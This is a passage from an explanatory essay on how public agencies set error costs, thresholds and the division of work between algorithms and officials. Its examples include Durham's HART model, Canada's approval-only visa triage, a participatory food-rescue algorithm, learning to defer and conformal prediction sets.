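| 20% | 90 | 40 | 130 | 250 | 400 |
| 40% | 20 | 70 | 90 | 300 | 150 |

With the first set of costs, 20 percent is the best of the three thresholds. With the second set, it costs more than twice as much as the 40 percent threshold, although the claims, scores and algorithm are the same.

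Accuracy cannot determine which threshold to choose. The 40 percent threshold is the most accurate, with 91 percent of claims decided correctly, compared with 87 percent at the office's chosen threshold. But an office that picks it for that reason treats a delayed tenant and a wrongful payment as equally bad. Even paying every claim unchecked would be 90 percent accurate. A better algorithm would reduce both kinds of error at a given threshold, but it would not change a/(a + b), which depends only on the costs of the errors.

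Kaivanto and Kwon (2015) make a similar point about the 5 percent significance level that scientists often use to decide whether a result counts. They consider it unsuitable for policy because it stays the same however serious the errors are. They also use this framework to interpret the precautionary principle, under which a government acts against a possible harm before it has proof. The equivalent in the benefits example is a missed claim so serious that the threshold falls towards zero and the office investigates everyone.

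By the same formula, a threshold *t* implies that a missed claim is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a needless investigation, or 9 times at 10 percent and 1.5 times at 40 percent. An office that picked 20 percent because it has staff for 150 investigations has in effect accepted a ratio of four to one, even if nobody discussed it. If its managers believe the ratio is nine to one, they need to double the number of investigations or admit that they are setting policy by budget.

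All this assumes that the scores are calibrated, meaning that one in five claims with a score of 20 percent is incorrect. It also assumes that every delay costs the same and every wrongful payment costs the same.

#### One threshold, two groups

A single threshold can affect two groups very differently even if the scores are calibrated for both. Suppose the algorithm gives only two scores, 10 and 30 percent, and 100 of 1,000 private tenants get the higher score, compared with 500 of 1,000 lodgers. With a threshold of 20 percent, the office delays 70 of the 880 private tenants whose claims are correct, or 8 percent. It delays 350 of the 800 lodgers whose claims are correct, or 44 percent.

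Kent and colleagues explain that this is a mathematical limit, not a programming fault. If the underlying rates differ between groups, a tool cannot, except in very unusual circumstances, be calibrated for each group and also make each kind of error at the same rate in every group. They would keep calibration, because without it officials have to guess what a score means for each person. They would treat the error rates as an ethical choice that depends on the use. The benefits office could set a higher threshold for lodgers to even out the delays, but it would then pay claims from lodgers that it would investigate if they came from private tenants.

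### How Durham police weighted HART's errors

HART's builders did treat some errors as worse than others. The model was a random forest of 509 decision trees. Each tree voted for high, moderate or low risk, and the group with the most votes became the forecast. This method lets builders make some errors rarer by making others more common. Urwin writes that "the organisation" decides on the cost ratios for this trade-off. The force most wanted to avoid a low forecast for someone who went on to commit a serious offence, which Urwin calls a very dangerous error. Urwin calls a high forecast for someone who committed no offence a "very cautious" error.

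Urwin tested the model on all 14,882 of the force's custody cases from 2013, which the builders had not used. The table shows the percentage of all cases in each combination:

| Forecast | Serious offence followed | Only less serious offence followed | No offence followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6.3% | 10.0% | 2.2% |
| Moderate | 4.9% | 32.5% | 13.6% |
| Low | 0.7% | 5.8% | 24.0% |

The model's forecasts were right in 62.8 percent of cases, down from the 68.5 percent estimated when it was built. Only a third of high-risk forecasts preceded a serious offence. Urwin puts more weight on the low-risk forecasts, 2.4 percent of which preceded a serious offence, and concludes that the force could be 98 percent sure of avoiding the worst case if officers followed the tool.

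That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because no serious offence followed in 88 percent of all cases. A tool that called everyone low risk would have been right about that 88 percent of the time. Of the cases that did lead to a serious offence, HART had put 41 percent in the moderate group, where they don't count towards the worst error. Calling the opposite error "cautious" takes the force's point of view. HART helped to select moderate-risk suspects for Checkpoint, a programme that let people avoid prosecution, so a suspect wrongly forecast as high risk could lose that chance.

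Urwin measures the cost ratios by dividing the number of one kind of error by the number of the other. Very cautious errors outnumbered very dangerous ones by 2.2 to 1 when the force built the model and by 3.1 to 1 in 2013. The model was the same both times, but the cases were different. Because the number of errors of each kind depends partly on who is arrested, we can't infer directly from it how bad the force thinks each error is. In the benefits office, a cost ratio of four to one produces 90 needless delays and 40 missed claims, an error ratio of 2.25 to 1. An agency that wants the public to judge its values should publish the costs it chose as well as the errors that resulted.

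Custody officers appear to have used a different standard. In autumn 2016 they made their own forecasts in 888 cases without seeing HART's. They rated 6 percent of cases high risk, while HART rated 15 percent high risk. They agreed with only about a tenth of HART's high-risk ratings. The form asked whether they thought the suspect would commit a serious offence, and an officer who saw a 30 percent chance could reasonably answer "no". Some of the disagreement may therefore have come from different weightings of errors rather than different information about the suspect. The difference in standards also complicates comparisons of accuracy. *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* (Thompson, 2022) reported that, after a two-year pilot, HART had been slightly more accurate overall than custody sergeants, but the force had not built it to maximise overall accuracy.

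Oswald and colleagues, including Urwin and the model's developer, responded to such problems with a checklist called ALGO-CARE. Its questions include whether a force can justify the percentages of false positives and false negatives and, if the force takes a precautionary approach, why. Durham stopped using HART in 2021. According to Fair Trials, the force said it lacked the resources to keep refining the model to the standard that ethical and legal oversight required.

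### A food charity that let people vote on the rules

HART's weights came from the police, whereas Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, tried to get weights from the people a system affects. They worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh that collects surplus food from shops and sends volunteers to deliver it to food pantries, shelters and similar organisations. Dispatchers chose the recipient of each donation, often for convenience, and a fifth of the recipients were getting 70 percent of the donations. Sending food to poorer areas could mean longer drives for volunteers, so the charity had to decide how much extra driving to accept for a fairer distribution.

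The study had twenty-three participants: three members of staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six from donors and six volunteers (one couple counted as a single participant). The researchers first chose eight factors from earlier interviews, including travel time, the poverty rate in the recipient's area and the time since its last donation. They left out addresses and types of organisation because these might have hinted at the clients' race or age and biased the answers.

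Each participant then answered 40 to 50 questions of the form "which of these two organisations should get the food?" A program used the answers to estimate how much weight the person gave to each factor. The program modelled a person's preference for a recipient as the weighted sum of the recipient's factors plus some random variation. Participants could also write their own scoring rules, for example by giving points for high poverty. Fifteen people finished every stage and compared the program's version of their views with their own rules on 50 new pairs. Ten preferred the program's version and five preferred their own rules.

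For each donation, every participant's model ranks all possible recipients, and the system combines the rankings by the Borda rule. With three recipients, first place earns two points, second place one and third place none. If one model ranks them A, B, C and another ranks them B, C, A, B wins with three points, while A gets two and C gets one. A dispatcher sees the top twelve recipients, with an explanation, and makes the final choice.

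Participants wanted some people's votes to count more than others'. On average they gave 46 percent of the voting power to staff, 24 percent to recipient organisations, 19 percent to volunteers and 11 percent to donors. Since the members of each group shared its voting power equally, one employee's vote counted about five times as much as one recipient organisation's.

Lee and colleagues tested the result on 1,760 donations from 2018:

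| Measure | Dispatchers' choices | Algorithm's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Share of donations going to the half of recipients that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Inequality between recipients (Gini index, 0 = equal, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm sent food to poorer areas without longer drives, which suggests that the dispatchers' habits had worked poorly for both aims. Greater equality alone would prove little, since choosing recipients at random brought the Gini index down to 32. The test was a simulation that included some of the practical limits dispatchers face, and no dispatcher chose from the twelve suggestions. It also didn't compare the algorithm with one designed by staff alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from involving others.

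Independently of the simulation, the process also helped staff discover that they disagreed about whether to favour large or medium-sized organisations. They had also assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but some volunteers gave the recipients' needs equal weight. One employee wondered whether she had been hearing mainly from the people who complained.

### Kidneys and exam grades

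Public participation has also shaped how the United States allocates kidneys from deceased donors. A national transplant network sets the rules, and its committees of transplant professionals and patient representatives spent about a decade revising them. An early proposal ranked patients largely by how many years of life a transplant would add, a prediction of benefit rather than risk. Critics objected because it would have moved many kidneys from older patients to younger ones. The network later proposed offering most kidneys to patients close in age to the donor, but dropped the idea after federal officials raised concerns about age discrimination.

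The rules that took effect in December 2014 were a compromise. The 20% of kidneys likely to last longest go first to the 20% of adult patients with the longest expected survival, while waiting time counts for much more in allocating the rest. The network also began to count waiting time from the start of dialysis, even for patients who joined the list later, which helped people whose doctors had referred them late, many of them Black. Because the network published simulations of each version of the rules, participants could argue about the likely effects on different groups. They still did not all share the same values at the end, and the process took years, which an agency with an urgent problem may not have.

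When the pandemic closed schools in 2020, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, had only months to find a way to award A-level grades, which decide university places, without exams. One of its main aims was to keep national results close to those of earlier years. Teachers predicted each student's grade and ranked the students in each subject. For larger groups, Ofqual's model used the rankings but did not use the predicted grades. It calculated a spread of grades, mainly from the school's past results, and assigned them in rank order. An outstanding student at a school with poor past results could therefore get a lower grade than any teacher thought fair. For very small groups, which were more common in private schools, Ofqual used the teachers' predicted grades.

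The journalist Adam Green (2021) recounts in *Algorithm and blues* that many students, often from poorer homes, got much worse results than they had expected, while private schools did unusually well. After a public outcry, the government withdrew the results and accepted the teachers' predictions. Green suggests that the affair arguably ended well, because people saw how the technology worked, objected and got it withdrawn. But universities had already turned some students away because of the first grades.

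The early choices explain much of what went wrong. A model can reproduce the national spread of grades almost perfectly and still give thousands of students the wrong grade, because matching the spread is a different target from getting each student's grade right. Teachers ranked their students, but the design gave them no way to show through the rankings that this year's class was better than the last. Ofqual had consulted the public on its general approach in the spring, before anyone could look up their own grade.

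### Do values chosen in advance hold up?

People's stated values can depend on how someone asks for them. Choosing between pairs of organisations reminded one of the charity's employees of her daily work, and she gave priority to travel time. When she wrote rules, she favoured poor areas. She kept the model based on her choices because she thought it was closer to what mattered in practice. A man from a recipient organisation chose his own rules because he believed that policy should start from principles, even though they matched only 76 percent of his answers and the learned model matched 90 percent. After writing their rules, thirteen participants answered further questions so that the program could update their models.

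The answers are still useful. The exercise helped one volunteer form a new view: she noticed that she had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided that size should not matter. But an agency should ask in more than one way, show people the consequences of their answers and let them revise. If the benefits office asked only "how many delays is one wrongful payment worth?", it might get a number that nobody would defend after meeting the tenants.

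Even stable values may not suit every use of a tool. Kent and colleagues argue that nobody can settle the balance of errors while designing it, because the right balance depends on how the tool is used. False alarms may be acceptable if they lead to extra protection for possible victims of domestic abuse, but not if they keep someone in jail before trial. Kent and colleagues want developers to report error rates at every possible threshold, so that users can choose one. They also call the thresholds "ultimately arbitrary", since two people with scores of 29 and 30 are nearly the same.

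Their first objection counts against a developer who fixes one setting for every customer, but it is weaker against an agency that sets a threshold for its own use and knows what will happen to people above it. The second is partly right. A threshold based on costs has a reason behind it, and the two expected costs are equal at that score, so a small difference in score on either side has little effect on the total cost, but it matters a great deal to a claimant who waits six weeks while a neighbour with almost the same score is paid at once.

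The harm each error does also varies between cases within one office. For a tenant who faces eviction, a delay might be as bad as a wrongful payment, which would raise the threshold from 20 to 50 percent. The office can build that higher threshold into the system if it knows about the eviction notice when it calculates the score. It can set several thresholds for circumstances it foresees, but a caseworker will still have to handle the rest.

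The harder objection concerns who sets the values. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, observes that research on human control usually focuses on the professional who uses a system, not the person whose life it affects. Moving human judgement to the stage when values are set could make this worse, because a claimant at least meets the caseworker but has no natural place in a meeting about error costs. Dekker and colleagues, in *Co-designing algorithms for governance*, argue for developing algorithms jointly with people from government and society, and describe doing so for a tool to manage supplies in a refugee camp. They note that calls for transparency and regulation come after an algorithm has been developed and leave the development itself largely unguided.

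Joint design does not guarantee that the people with most at stake take part. The Pittsburgh study left out the people who eat the food. According to Lee and colleagues, these clients generally knew nothing about the delivery process and the charity had no contact details for them, so staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them. The participants had signed up in reply to an email, and all but one were white. One volunteer who did take part lost some trust in the charity when she saw how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food, the factors she cared about most. In the vote among participants' models, each employee's model counted for nearly five times as much as hers.

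A benefits office has less excuse for not consulting claimants, because it has all their addresses. It could pay a group of them, including people whose correct claims it had delayed, to help set the cost of each error. They might disagree with each other or with the taxpayers who fund the benefit, and the office would still have to decide how much each group's view should count.

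## Dividing cases between the algorithm and officials

In the benefits office, a threshold turns scores into recommendations, but a caseworker still handles all 1,000 claims. While setting up the system, the office could also decide which claims need a caseworker. It might let the software approve claims but never refuse them. Or it might estimate whether the software or a caseworker is less likely to get each kind of claim wrong, and divide the claims accordingly.

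The simpler option is an outcome rule, under which the software can approve applications and an official decides the rest. The software's mistakes therefore harm the public rather than applicants. Applicants don't appeal against a benefit or visa they wanted, so the agency has to look for wrongful approvals itself.

### Canada's visitor visas

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) has used such a rule since 2018. Applicants for a visitor visa must be eligible, which means meeting the programme's requirements, and admissible, which depends on matters such as security, criminal record and health. The software can approve eligibility but cannot refuse it or decide admissibility.

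McEvenue and Mann (2021), in *Developing guidance for the responsible use of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, describe how Canada's immigration department built its system for triaging visitor visa applications. McEvenue was a policy director there and Mann a government lawyer. The department chose visitor visas because many applications were routine, the numbers were growing fast, the data were good and the stakes were lower than for permanent residence. It had no plans to automate humanitarian applications or the risk assessments that people can receive before removal from Canada. Nalbandian (2021), in *Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications*, objects that a visa to see a dying relative is not low-stakes for the person who needs it.

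The department began with online applications from China and India. For China, its data scientists trained a model on more than 180,000 decisions the Beijing office made between 2015 and 2017, looking for the factors that had led to almost unanimous approval. A senior officer reviewed the resulting rules before the department used them.

Rules written by experienced officers first remove applications that need closer attention, such as those involving a possible security threat or a child travelling alone. The model then sorts the remaining applications into three tiers, as Nalbandian learned from interviews with officials. In tier 1, which might include a returning visitor with a good travel history, the software approves eligibility. An officer then checks admissibility and makes the final decision. In tiers 2 and 3, an officer decides both eligibility and admissibility without a recommendation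 from the model.

By late 2019 the model had sorted more than 160,000 applications and approved the eligibility of more than 55,000, about a third. In January 2022 the department extended the system to all visitor-visa applications from outside Canada. IRCC (2022) reported that the system made it possible to assess routine files 87 percent faster. Similar tools now approve eligibility for spouses and for several kinds of work permit, according to IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*. For some electronic travel authorisations, which are simpler than visas, software also gives final approval. IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a briefing note for the minister, states that none of the department's automated systems can refuse an application or recommend that an officer refuse it.

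#### What officers know about the sorting

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that, according to the department's impact assessment, officers will not know the triage rules or receive the system's analysis. This should make officers less likely to defer to the software, but an officer who has to check only admissibility can still guess that the software has already approved eligibility.

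Reviewers from Canada's foreign ministry raised this problem with a related work-permit tool. They warned that officers might be less strict about admissibility if they knew the tool had approved eligibility, according to IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*. IRCC replied that it had left the triage rules out of the user manual and that staff would fully assess a random sample of applications twice a week. It also acknowledged the opposite risk, that officers might refuse more of the applications the tool had not approved.

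Visa officers can overturn an automatic approval, according to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*. But Nalbandian found that the department had told them not to revisit eligibility unless something relevant came up while they were checking admissibility or the passport. That instruction limits the usefulness of their power to overturn approvals.

The department relies more on a daily blind check, in which officers fully assess 10 percent of tier 1 applications without being told that the model has approved eligibility. McEvenue and Mann report that officers agreed with the model 99.5 percent of the time. This is good evidence that officers would have approved nearly all of these applicants themselves. It doesn't show that the approvals were correct, because the model learned from decisions by officers applying much the same standards. The sample also comes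 only from tier 1, so it can't be used to estimate how many straightforward applicants the model left in the other tiers. The department also tracks whether approved visitors break the terms of their stay. This test is more independent, and McEvenue and Mann report very few adverse outcomes.

A senior official, a director general, approved the officers' rules and became the decision-maker of record for every automatic approval of eligibility. This makes a particular person responsible when the rules are set. Nalbandian could not establish what part, if any, the director general plays when an applicant challenges a decision.

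### What the impact assessment and peer review left out

Two public documents examine the visitor-visa system. The impact assessment is a standard government questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. Only nine of the questions about risk ask for a long explanation. The peer review is a 2018 report by the National Research Council, a government research organisation. Das and colleagues analysed both:

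| Document | What it examined | What it left out or barely covered |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Use of personal data, bias testing (including by gender), audit trails, overrides, ways to challenge a decision | Which facts the model uses, how it defines the tiers, how sorting affects waiting times, the role of nationality and wealth |
| Peer review | Training and testing of the model, the small number of refusals in the data, ease of explanation, retraining | How officers decide the cases they receive |

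The assessment rated the system's overall impact as moderate, the second of four levels, and its effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". One reason it gave for the lower rating was that the software makes only positive decisions. It also mentioned records of bias tests and overrides, but many of these are not public, so outsiders can't check them.

The peer reviewers praised the model because it is a decision tree, a series of if-then questions that people can follow. They suggested experimenting with more complex models, but the department kept the trees because they were easier to explain. The reviewers also endorsed retraining the model every three months. Their review came before Canada's directive on automated decisions, and the department's catalogue entry, IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022), acknowledges that the review does not cover everything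 the directive requires. The review also came more than three years before the department added a separate model for applicants from outside China and India.

### Delay and suspicion in the remaining queue

An approval-only system can still harm the people it doesn't approve, because they may wait longer or face more suspicion. Das and colleagues read Reddit discussions in which visa applicants described missed family visits, job offers with deadlines and a pregnant woman who wanted her parents with her for the birth. One applicant wrote that the processing time had risen from about 210 days to more than 390. The posts are not a representative sample, and they can't show that the sorting made anyone wait longer. But they describe harms of waiting that the impact assessment missed because it contained so little about time.

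The remaining applicants may gain or lose, depending on how the department uses the time it saves. If officers spend that time on complex files, everyone may get a faster decision, which is the department's stated aim. If applications increase or staff leave, the time saved may benefit only applicants with routine files. The minister's briefing note concedes that complexity will always be a key factor in how long an application takes.

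It is harder to measure whether a flag makes officers more suspicious. In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, the immigration lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed said that officers tend to look for reasons to refuse a file flagged as high risk. She also pointed to internal figures suggesting that they spend less than two minutes on each application. Another lawyer, Yameena Ansari, said that applicants have no formal way to challenge their triage category. The department trains officers not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse. New Canadian Media reports that nobody has independently reviewed whether the triage leads to uneven outcomes.

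Officers' refusal rates can rise without officers becoming harsher. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 applicants deserve a visa and the software approves 340 of those 800. Officers assess the other 660 files in full, and 460 of those applicants deserve a visa. The correct refusal rate for the files officers assess in full has risen from 20 to 30 percent, although every applicant gets the same result as before. To find out whether officers have become harsher, the department would have to compare their decisions with earlier decisions on similar files.

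The rule also allows software to select people for extra scrutiny. Since 2023 the department has used machine learning to find patterns in confirmed cases of fraud and identify new applications that may need verification. It does not send the tool's output directly to the officers who decide those applications. An applicant the tool selects may still have to wait while someone checks their documents, even if no software recommends a refusal.

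### An aid queue that can reject no one

Unlike a visa office, which can approve everyone who qualifies, an aid agency with a fixed budget can't help everyone in need. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes a model for ranking households that need humanitarian aid and applies a similar rule, that the system "may not reject anyone on its own". The model is meant to learn from people's answers to dilemmas about who should get help first. A planning program then uses the ranking and the budget to build a queue for human review. Staff can veto the system's suggestions, change the weights of its seven ethical criteria and see how those weights produced a household's rank.

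The rule exists because automated targeting can miss many of the people it is meant to help. Nowak cites a programme in Togo that used mobile-phone data to find the poorest households. In a rural evaluation, it missed 53 percent of those it should have reached.

Nowak tested AllotNet on simulated people because real aid decisions have no agreed list of correct answers. Nowak gave these people fixed moral preferences, simulated 5.6 million sessions in which they answered the dilemmas, and checked whether the model could recover the preferences. The model passed all 16 checks, although Nowak describes two of them as weaker than their titles suggest. The planning program came within 1 percent of the best possible result. Nowak has not yet trained the model on real data. The test therefore shows that the method can find preferences of the kind Nowak built into the data, but not that real people's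 answers have the same structure or that aid workers would use the queue well.

Even if the model ranks households well, a queue can exclude people without rejecting them. Suppose 9,000 households apply and there is money for 5,000. The household in place 7,000 receives neither a refusal nor aid. Unless staff have time to look below place 5,000 and move households up, the ranking in effect determines who gets no aid. An agency that adopts the rule should therefore set aside staff time to review households below the funding cutoff.

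### Learning to defer

An approval-only rule divides cases by outcome, so it gives officials every likely refusal, including cases that software might judge more accurately. Learning to defer is a method of training a model to defer the cases that a person is expected to judge better, which means passing them to the person without a decision or recommendation.

Let *x* be the recorded facts of a case, *y* the correct decision, *m(x)* the model's decision and *h* the official's. Let *r(x)* be 1 if the system defers the case and 0 if it keeps it. The loss ℓ is the cost of a wrong decision, and *c* is the cost of the official's time. Training looks for the *m* and *r* that make the average of this expression as small as possible:

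(1 − r(x)) ℓ(m(x), y) + r(x) [ℓ(h, y) + c]

Because *r(x)* is either 0 or 1, only one half of the expression counts in any case. If every error costs 1, the system should defer when:

P(model wrong | x) > P(official wrong | x) + c

Suppose the benefits office receives 500 routine claims and 500 irregular ones, such as claims from people with several employers. The algorithm gets 5 percent of the routine claims and 20 percent of the irregular ones wrong, while a caseworker gets 10 percent of both wrong. The expected numbers of errors are:

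| Who decides | Errors on routine claims | Errors on irregular claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm decides all | 25 | 100 | 125 |
| Caseworker decides all | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Algorithm decides routine claims, caseworker decides irregular ones | 25 | 50 | 75 |

The split produces fewer errors than the algorithm or the caseworker would alone, and nobody has to check anyone else's decision. Compared with full automation, it prevents 50 errors but requires a caseworker to decide 500 claims. It is therefore worthwhile if preventing one error is worth more than the time a caseworker needs to decide ten claims. But there is little evidence that such gains occur in practice, because very few of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled had divided the work in advance.

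#### Ways to choose which cases to defer

An older method defers to an official whenever the model's confidence is low, regardless of the official's skill, so it can send cases to someone more likely to get them wrong. If the algorithm gets 20 percent of claims with foreign documents wrong and caseworkers get 30 percent wrong, deferring 100 such claims adds ten errors. In *Predict Responsibly* (2018), Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced the term "learning to defer" for models that also factor in the accuracy and biases of the person who receives the case.

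An agency can do this in two steps, by building the best model it can and then estimating where the model and the officials each go wrong. It can also train the model and the deferral rule together. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows how to do so from a sample of an expert's decisions. Joint training helps because the model doesn't have to be good at cases it will pass on. Suppose a second algorithm makes errors on 3 percent of routine claims and 35 percent of irregular ones. Used alone, it would make 190 errors, compared with the first algorithm's 125. If a caseworker takes the irregular claims, the total is 65 errors with the second algorithm and 75 with the first.

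Limited staff time changes the division again. If caseworkers can decide only 300 claims, the office should give them the claims where they improve most on the algorithm. If all irregular claims look equally hard, the first algorithm decides 200 of them and total errors rise to 95.

In *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025), the person instead decides which cases to hand to an algorithm, which then acts without review. The person and the algorithm see different facts about each case. The paper proves that the algorithm that performs best on its own can produce far worse results when paired with a person than one designed for the cases people will hand over. A flight-booking program, for instance, should be designed for holiday trips if its users always book business trips themselves.

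Finding the best design is computationally hard in general, but Greenwood and colleagues give efficient methods for several types of problem. They also simulated a designer who repeatedly adjusts the algorithm to the cases people hand over. This often worked quite well but did not always find the best design. These results come from mathematics and simulations, so they don't show how well real officials would choose which cases to hand over.

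When officials have information that the algorithm lacks, it matters whether they or the algorithm choose who decides each case. An algorithm can't defer a claim to a caseworker because of an employer's letter that isn't in its data. A caseworker who has read the letter can keep the claim, but may not know that the algorithm is unusually reliable for that kind of employer. If caseworkers choose, they also have to look at every claim first, which uses up some of the time the division was meant to save.

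### Past decisions as the answer key

Both ways of dividing cases depend on knowing which past decisions were right, but agencies often know only what an official decided. If the office treats the caseworker's decision as the correct answer in the deferral formula, *h* always equals *y* and the formula never counts the caseworker as wrong. If staff time costs nothing, the formula then favours deferring every claim that the model might get wrong, however poor the caseworker's judgement. The office needs a separate source of correct answers, such as full investigations of a random sample of claims. Appeals are less useful because only some claimants make them.

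With approval-only software, past unfairness can affect who is approved quickly. If officers used to refuse too many people from one country, few applicants from there would resemble the earlier cases that officers almost always approved. Most would stay in the slower queue, even though the software never refused anyone. Bellissimo Law Group raised this concern in a brief to the Canadian Parliament, noting that the technology is based on data from past decisions. According to New Canadian Media, a parliamentary committee concluded in 2022 that racial bias had contributed to low approval rates for French-speaking African students. That finding concerns study permits, so it doesn't prove bias in visitor visas, but it is a good reason to compare how often applicants of different nationalities with similar circumstances reach tier 1.

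### Tired officials and a changing mix of cases

The 10 percent error rate in the benefits example assumes that caseworkers remain as accurate when they see only irregular claims, but they may not. Difficult files are tiring, and people who no longer see ordinary claims may lose their sense of what one looks like. If their error rate on irregular claims rose to 15 percent, the split would produce 100 errors, as many as when a caseworker decided every claim at the original rate. At 20 percent it would produce 125, and the office would be paying caseworkers for decisions no more accurate than the algorithm's.

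The office could give caseworkers some routine claims too. Giving them 50 of the 500 would add between two and three errors on average, because the algorithm is better at those claims. But if this kept caseworkers' error rate on irregular claims from rising by even one percentage point, it would prevent five errors. Canada's daily blind check gives officers some routine files, although its purpose is to check the model.

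The division can also go out of date. Suppose a new type of tenancy makes 100 irregular claims look routine, so the algorithm decides them itself and gets 20 of them wrong. Caseworkers may not notice because they never see those claims. If the number of irregular claims grows instead, the system may correctly defer them but leave claimants waiting for a caseworker. The office therefore has to monitor both the error rate on claims the algorithm decides and the length of the queue.

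In 2021 Nalbandian noted that the data behind the Canadian models were about five years old, and that the department had not explained how often it retrained them. The department updated the China and India models in January 2022. Retraining is harder now that officers no longer make independent eligibility decisions on most tier 1 applications. If the department counted the software's approvals as correct answers, a new model would reproduce the old one's mistakes. The blind sample avoids this problem for the applications it includes. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), a briefing for a Senate committee, confirms that the department still sends a share of automatically approved applications for full human review, but does not give the percentage.

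## Limiting the options from which an official chooses

An agency can also split a single case between the algorithm and an official. The algorithm rules out some of the possible answers and the official chooses from the rest. This short list is called a prediction set if the agency builds it to contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as nine times in ten. The official must choose from the list if it is strict, but may choose another answer if it is optional.

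Lists would do little for the benefits office, where a caseworker can only pay a claim or investigate it. A list would either include both options, which does not narrow the choice, or only one, which leaves the caseworker nothing to decide. Lists suit decisions with more possible answers, such as how much support a disabled person should get.

A caseworker who sees one recommendation has to decide in each case whether to trust it, which people often do badly. With a strict list, the caseworker instead only has to pick the best of the listed answers, which should be easier with two than with five. But if the list omits the right answer, the caseworker is certain to be wrong. The agency can make this happen less often by using longer lists, but those give the caseworker less help.

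### Building a list by conformal prediction

The usual way to build such lists is conformal prediction, which works with any model that gives each possible answer a probability. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe the common version. Suppose a council places people in one of five support categories and wants the right category on the list at least 90 percent of the time. It would take four steps:

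1. Set aside 99 past cases for which it knows the right category and which it did not use to train the model.
2. For each case, measure how poorly the right category fits, according to the model. A simple measure of misfit is one minus the category's probability.
3. Sort the 99 misfit scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th as the cutoff. With *n* cases and an accepted error rate of *α*, the cutoff is score number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
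4. For each new applicant, calculate the misfit of all five categories and keep those that do not exceed the cutoff.

If the 90th score is 0.80, a new applicant might get this result:

| Support category | Model's probability | Misfit | On the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly visits | 0.50 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Daily visits | 0.25 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Advice only | 0.15 | 0.85 | No |
| Supported housing | 0.07 | 0.93 | No |
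| Residential care | 0.03 | 0.97 | No |

The caseworker then chooses between weekly and daily visits. The list would have three categories for an applicant whose probabilities were 0.30, 0.25, 0.22, 0.13 and 0.10, but only one for an applicant with a single category at 0.90. Varying the list's length in this way seems to help. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports experiments on three tasks in which people were more accurate with conformal lists than with fixed-length lists, although both kinds contained the right answer equally often.

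### A guarantee on average

The method works because of a simple fact about rankings. If the new case comes from the same mix as the 99 old ones, the misfit of its right category is equally likely to take any place among the 100 scores. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of being low enough to stay on the list. If no two scores are tied, the guarantee also has an upper limit:

1 − α ≤ P(right answer on the list) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

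In the council's case, this means between 90 and 91 percent. The model's probabilities don't have to be accurate, although a poor model will produce long lists. But the mix of cases has to stay the same, so a change in the law or in who applies can break the guarantee.

The 90 percent rate is an average over all applicants. If the model's probabilities are accurate, the applicant in the table has a 25 percent chance of belonging in a category that the list leaves out. Easier cases bring the average back up. Hullman and colleagues note that some applied papers wrongly describe this kind of guarantee as "personalized". Mathematicians have proved that no method can guarantee the rate for each individual without further assumptions about the data.

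An agency can guarantee the rate separately for each of several groups if it has enough past cases from each. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) found in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* that this can make outcomes less equal, even though it sounds fairer. They gave 600 people one of three tasks: naming occupations from photographs, naming them from short biographies, or recognising emotions in recordings. Some participants also saw lists, which they were free to ignore. In the biography task, ordinary lists raised the odds of a correct answer by 46 percent for women's biographies and 63 percent for men's. Lists with equal guarantees for both groups raised the odds by 91 and 44 percent. The gap between groups also widened in the other two tasks.

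Cresswell and colleagues explain that when a model is less accurate for one group, it needs longer lists to include the right category as often for that group as for others, and longer lists are less helpful to the people choosing from them. They recommend similar list lengths for all groups instead. The council could not safely apply that advice to a strict list. If the list omitted the right category more often for one group, more people in that group would have no chance of a correct decision, however good their caseworker was.

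### Comparing strict and optional lists

The largest comparison is by Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*. They recruited 2,751 people online to identify what was in 1,200 blurred images, with 16 possible answers such as bear, bicycle and oven. Some participants had to choose from the list. Others saw the same kind of list plus the option "Other", which let them give any answer. The participants gave 194,407 answers in total.

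People were right 76.0 percent of the time without lists, while the model's top answer was right 84.8 percent of the time. The strict list led to more correct answers than the optional one at every list setting that performed reasonably well. People also did better with shorter lists, as long as the right answer was on them, except on easy images.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain the result by comparing two counts for the optional list. People correctly chose an answer missing from the list less often than they chose a wrong answer when the right one was on it. This doesn't fully explain the difference, because some of those wrong answers were also on the list, so a strict list would not have prevented them.

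The study also tested the freedom to choose outside the list under unfavourable conditions. Participants were given the same blurred image as the model and no extra information that could help them recognise when the list was wrong. A caseworker who has visited the applicant's home may have much more information than the model. The participants were also not trained experts, and every image had an undisputed right answer.

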